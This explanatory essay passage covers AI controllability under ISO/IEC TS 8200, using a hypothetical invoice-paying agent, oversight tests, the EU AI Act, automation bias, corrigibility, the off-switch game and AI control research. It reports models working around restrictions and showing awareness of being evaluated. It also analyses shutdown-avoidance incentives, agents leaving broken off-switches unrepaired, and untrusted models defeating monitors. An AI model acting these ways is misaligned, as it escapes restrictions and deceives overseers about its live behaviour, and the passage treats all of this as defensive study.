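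Controllability has another meaning for car makers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in the car safety standard ISO 26262, it is the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions. The classes run from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), so a higher number means less control. Because the scale assumes an attentive driver, it cannot apply directly to driverless cars.

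### From inception to validation

The headings of clauses 8 and 9 give an order of work. The table's middle column contains only public information, and the last column contains suggestions for the invoice agent.

| Stage | Public content of TS 8200 | Suggested work on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (8.2) | Heading only | Set the largest acceptable loss and name the people who may take over |
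| Design (8.3) | Clause 5: identify states and target states. Headings on approach, architecture, training data, risk management and safety-critical systems | List the states, control points and fallbacks |
| Development (8.4) | Heading only, announcing suggestions | Build the pause, cancellation and logging functions |
| Verification (9.1) | Headings on the process, its output, and functional and non-functional tests | Check each function and its speed against the requirements |
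| Validation (9.2) | Headings on the process, its output and retrospective validation | Check that the clerk on duty can keep the loss within the limit |

Verification and validation can give different answers. A pause function may meet its requirement to act within two seconds, but the company could still lose too much because nobody notices the fault in time. Annexes A and B give examples of how to document the output of each stage, so an assessor can reasonably ask a supplier for both sets of records.

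Collaborative control (6.11), the requirements for systems that keep learning (7.2.2) and the controllability levels (7.3) are also public only as headings, and clause 3 defines none of them. The contents list in the ISO/IEC preview puts the levels on page 21 and the next clause on page 22, so the section on levels is short. If a product is advertised with a controllability level, buyers should ask for the wording of that level and evidence that the product meets it.

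When a system keeps learning, retraining can create states that nobody has tested. Yet another SC 42 specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), says that an AI system "should have a mechanism to adapt dynamically" to changes in its data. Each adaptation makes earlier evidence of control less reliable, so a company that follows both documents would do well to repeat its main control tests after every update.

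### A fault in the invoice agent

Suppose the agent pays 20 invoices a minute, at an average of 400 euros each, and a fault makes every payment wrong. Nobody notices for 10 minutes, and takeover takes another 90 seconds, during which the agent keeps paying. The fault affects 20 × 11.5 = 230 payments, worth 92,000 euros.

Now suppose that the company can cancel each payment for 5 minutes, and that takeover cancels everything still pending. This saves the last 100 payments, and the company loses 130, worth 52,000 euros. The general formula is:

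loss = payments per minute × average amount × (detection time + takeover time − cancellation period)

If the result is negative, the loss is zero. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Payments lost | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 52,000 |
| Instant takeover | 100 | 40,000 |
| Half the payment rate | 65 | 26,000 |
| Detection in 5 minutes | 30 | 12,000 |
| Cancellation period of 10 minutes | 30 | 12,000 |
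| Detection in 3.5 minutes | 0 | 0 |

A minute saved on either detection or takeover is worth 8,000 euros. But takeover lasts only a minute and a half, so even a perfect switch would save at most 12,000 euros, while faster detection can prevent the whole loss. A company that notices faults within a minute but needs 10 minutes to take over should improve the switch instead.

Control has a cost, which TS 8200 defines as the resources spent plus the external effects. If only one payment in ten is wrong, the same takeover cancels 10 wrong payments and 90 correct ones, and the suppliers have to wait. A more sensitive alarm finds faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Each false alarm delays 300 payments if the clerk needs 15 minutes to investigate. The company has to weigh these delays against the losses in the table.

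### Tests for an assessor

Suppose the company decides that it will accept no loss from a fault of this kind. Detection and takeover together must then take less than 5 minutes, for example 3 minutes for detection and 90 seconds for takeover, with 30 seconds to spare. An assessor could check this with the following tests, most of them on a copy of the system:

1. **Detection.** Feed forged invoices to the agent at an unannounced time during a normal shift, and measure how long the clerk takes to notice.
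2. **Takeover under load.** Run the agent at 20 payments a minute or more, and measure the time from the alarm to the last new payment.
3. **Cancellation.** Cancel all pending payments, including some that are almost 5 minutes old, and check the result in the bank's records instead of the agent's log.
4. **Interruption.** Pause the agent in the middle of a payment, and compare the bank's records with the company's accounts.
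5. **Lost connection.** Cut the link between the clerk and the agent. The agent should stop paying, and the clerk should see that the link is down.
6. **Authority.** Have someone without permission try to take over, and then have an authorized deputy try while the clerk is away.
7. **Return.** Hand control back, and check that the agent neither resumes the fault nor pays an invoice twice.

The second test matters because a system that responds well when idle may slow down when busy. TS 25058 recommends measuring timing in the production environment, with the computing resources the system uses there. It also recommends testing for conflicts, such as a model retraining on the computers that handle live work. If the invoice agent retrains every hour, the assessor should time a takeover during retraining. TS 25058 deliberately sets no thresholds, so the company must choose its own.

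One successful demonstration is weak evidence that a handover works reliably. A handover that fails one time in five has about an even chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.8³ = 0.51). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, an assessor needs 29 independent rehearsals without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a human takeover, the rehearsals should include different clerks and shifts.

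### Signs of failure

An assessor can often find serious weaknesses before running any test, such as a state that nobody can observe. If the supplier demonstrates a stop button but can't show which reading would make someone press it, the ten-minute delay in the example is likely in practice.

A control point may also lack an authorized controller. The company may have a pause button but no rota naming who may use it at night or when the clerk is ill. Only an authorized person counts as a controller, and that person may be unavailable at those times. The assessor should compare the list of control points with the list of people and programs permitted to use them, and look for gaps in the hours covered.

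The third is a handover that nobody has rehearsed under load. Suppliers like to demonstrate takeover with a handful of invoices on an idle server, but TS 8200 lists lack of resources as one cause of an out of control state, and a test on an idle server won't reveal a shortage. The assessor should ask when the last rehearsal took place, at what payment rate, and with which version of the model.

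## Whether a controllable system is also overseen and aligned

If the invoice agent passes all seven tests, the company knows that its clerks noticed forged invoices and stopped the agent in time. It doesn't know whether the clerks will be as alert after a year without an alarm, which is a question of human oversight. It also doesn't know whether the agent will behave in live work as it did in the tests. That depends partly on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

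### TS 8200 compared with Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The left column of the table follows the summary of Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), and the middle column covers the public parts of TS 8200.

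| Article 14: overseers should be able to | Nearest match in TS 8200 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | States that qualified people can observe through logs, debugging and breakpoints | Knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs too much | None, even among the headings | Any check on how often people accept wrong outputs |
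| Interpret outputs correctly | A system that represents its states to the controller | Help with judging a single output |
| Decide not to use an output, or override it | A system that accepts and executes instructions | A person who makes the decision |
| Interrupt the system or stop it in a safe state | Safe states, transitions and control points | A person who can use them |

Controllability and oversight match most closely on stopping the system. The match is weaker than it looks on interpretation, because a system's state is different from its output. A loan model can be in the state "operating normally" while it wrongly refuses an applicant, and the loan officer needs information about that applicant. To ignore a recommendation, the officer needs the authority to disagree and enough time to read the file, but may not need a control point.

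TS 8200 allows the controller to be a program, which may be the better choice for the first response because it can pause payments within seconds. To keep human oversight, the company could require a clerk to decide whether payments resume.

### When Article 14 applies, and the missing European standard

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The bank with the loan model therefore has until December 2027 to comply. The invoice agent probably falls outside Article 14, because paying suppliers is not among the listed high-risk uses.

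A provider can meet Article 14 in any way that works, but a harmonised standard makes compliance easier to show. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, according to that month's update of the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

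The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) reproduces the draft's contents list, which covers most of what the table shows as missing from TS 8200. The list has headings on testing for automation bias, helping people interpret outputs, and training material. Four functions let the designated person intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Other headings deal with how fast people must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. But the part on automation bias takes up less than a page, so the draft may leave much of the test for the provider to decide.

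The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry ends positively, the European standards organizations can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are made on 27 November 2026.

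### SC 42's oversight guidance and the official assessments

SC 42's own draft on the subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025. ISO/IEC accepted comments until 16 February 2026, which left little time before the trustworthiness group's target of publishing in March. A supplier that cites 42105 should state whether it used the draft or a published edition.

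Even once published, 42105 may do little to show compliance with the Act. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, documents with only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The brief states that an oversight standard must set requirements for choosing, building and testing oversight measures, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. It also notes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, while the Act protects individuals. The brief does not represent the Commission's official position.

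Europe's standards committee seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The trade union confederation ETUC (2024) reported that the committee declined to develop its trustworthiness standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

One of the three SC 42 documents, TR 24028, has an official score. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), a JRC study, compared 22 standards with the Commission's original proposal for the Act. It divided each of eight requirements into parts and counted the parts for which a standard had relevant text. TR 24028 scored 0.33 on human oversight, or one part out of three, 0.5 on transparency, and zero on the other six requirements, including risk management. Its overall score of 0.41 is the average of the two nonzero scores. The average across all eight requirements would be about 0.10.

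These scores measure whether relevant text exists, not how good it is. Three standards, including a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, scored full marks or close to it for oversight, but Nativi and De Nigris found that these standards mostly gave broad guidance. The study did not score TR 24368 or TS 8200. A later JRC report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements. European standards were due to fill many of the remaining gaps.

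### Do overseers catch errors?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

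Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the errors. The radiologists also gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right, so a test of overseers should count the good outputs they reject as well as the bad ones they accept. Errors may be harder to catch in real conditions, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and people who see one error in a thousand cases have less reason to stay alert.

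De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found a more encouraging result outside the laboratory. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, which the researchers could compare with corrected ones. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

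The hotline staff had their own information, including what the caller had told them. This probably explains part of the difference, though the radiologists could see the images too. A clerk who sees only the invoice agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The company should give the clerk the original invoice and the supplier's payment history, and add some wrong payments to the clerk's normal work to measure how many the clerk misses.

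### Systems that can obey but don't

The second condition of TS 8200 is that a system can accept and execute instructions, and TS 8200 assumes that a system that can do so will. A system that can stop but carries on is in an unsafe state if it causes harm, but it does not meet the definition of being out of control.

One listed cause of an out of control state is "system defection". This more likely means a defect, since the same list includes communication interruption and resource limitation. But "defection" usually means changing sides, so a reader might think it covers a system that turns against its controller. The list is open, so an organization could add "the system pursues another aim" to its own version. It would then need a way to test for that, and none of the public headings of TS 8200 mentions one.

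TR 24368 has some of the necessary vocabulary. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines agency as the "ability to define one's goals and act upon them". But its theme of human control is about people reviewing decisions, and the report gives no method for finding out which goals a system acts on.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied what it would take for a system to accept correction. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its existing goals may give it a reason not to. It should:

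- tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve its makers' ability to correct it, including when it builds or modifies other systems.

A stop test covers only part of the first item.

Suppose an agent's expected reward is 10 points for continuing its task and 4 for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button. The agent has an incentive to avoid having the button pressed. If its designers raise the reward for shutdown to 15, it has an incentive to get the button pressed, and it may stop doing useful work.

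One proposal is to make the agent indifferent to being shut down. The designers add a correction to the shutdown reward, equal to the expected value of carrying on minus the expected value of shutting down. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, the correction is 6, so it expects 10 points either way.

But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken button lowers the agent's score by 1 point, it gets 10 points by ignoring the fault and 9 by fixing it. The invoice agent's link to the clerk could therefore stay down until a person noticed. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

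### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) examines when a system's own objective would give it a reason to leave a decision to a person. In the paper's model, the system aims to satisfy the person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the system off.

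Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three options have these average values:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a perfectly informed person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. If *U* is the value of the action and E means the average, the gain from deferring is

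gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative when the person is perfectly informed, but it shrinks as the system becomes more certain.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a system is already certain whether the action is good or bad, it gains nothing by asking. When it is certain the action is bad, it can switch itself off.

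Human error further weakens the incentive to defer. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the first example is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is 4.6 at a 10% error rate and 1.8 at 30%. Above about 43%, the system would do better to switch itself off. A system that is 99% sure does better by acting alone if the person errs more than about 2% of the time.

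Automation bias produces more one-sided errors. Suppose the overseer allows every good action but catches only some of the bad ones. With the 46% catch rate of the most experienced radiologists, deferring in the first example is worth 6 − 8 × 0.54, or about 1.7. With the inexperienced radiologists' 20% rate, it is worth −0.4, which is worse than leaving the system off. These figures are only an illustration, because classifying mammograms is a different task from approving actions, but they show that poor oversight can remove both the system's reason to defer and the organization's reason to run the system.

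The game also assumes that the system's aim is to satisfy the person's preferences. A system with some other fixed aim would not treat the person's decision as useful information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that the incentive can also fail when designers give the system a mistaken model of human preferences. It is also unclear how well either theory describes language models, which developers don't build as explicit maximizers of expected value. The calculations show which incentives would follow from certain aims, but they don't predict what a particular model will do.

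### The two conditions and verification against 2026 evidence

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. This differs from refusing a stop command, so the report doesn't show that the models failed the second condition of TS 8200. But it shows that a system can meet that condition and still fail to respect limits when nobody is instructing it at the time.

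The first condition requires a system to represent its states to the controller. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now support monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. TS 8200 accepts observable characteristics as well as internal parameters, so a designer can meet the condition without such tools. For the invoice agent, the bank's record of payments is a better basis for control than an interpretation of what the model was computing.

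Verification is less reliable if the system can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from 29 successful rehearsals, which counts only if the system behaves the same way in live work. If it can tell the two apart, more rehearsals of the same kind will not help. The company should also run some takeovers on the live system, at times when a pause does little harm, and compare its behaviour with the rehearsal results.

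### The case for building controls anyway

Some controls work whatever the system's aims are. If the bank blocks the account, the agent's payments stop, whether they were caused by a software fault, a forged invoice or an unintended goal. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or even receive a message. TS 8200 can cover this kind of control because its definition of a system includes a note that a complete system includes all the associated equipment and software. A designer can therefore include the agent's account and permissions in the system and treat the block as a change of state.

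*AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a research programme. It tested safety measures on the assumption that a capable model might be trying to defeat them. In the experiments, a stronger, untrusted model wrote code, a weaker, trusted model checked it, and people could review only a small share. Some combinations of these measures caught far more planted faults than simpler combinations did. The results show that developers can improve safety without first establishing whether a model is aligned. The experiments used short programming problems, though, so they don't show that the same measures would contain today's agents.

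Controls are also worth having because most failures, such as overloaded servers and forged invoices, can be explained without reference to a model's aims. Nobody can yet verify those aims reliably, so an organization that gave up stop functions until alignment was solved would be unprotected against ordinary faults in the meantime.

### How controls can give false assurance

A control can lead an organization to take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the earlier example, the ability to cancel pending payments cut the loss from 92,000 to 52,000 euros. If the company feels safer and doubles the agent's payment rate, the same fault costs 104,000 euros, more than the original 92,000.

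*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a broader version of this argument. It reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. A controllability claim could have the same effect. If the night clerk misses a wrong payment, the company can point to the pause button, although it never measured whether clerks notice such payments.

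This objection is strongest where a control depends on the system's cooperation or on a person's constant attention, and much weaker against a bank's block on an account. Its strength also depends on how suppliers word their claims. A buyer who is told "the agent is under human control" may assume that someone is watching and that the agent will comply. A buyer can check a narrower claim, such as "clerks stopped the agent within 90 seconds in all 29 rehearsals, 5 of them on the live system, and the bank can block the account without the agent."
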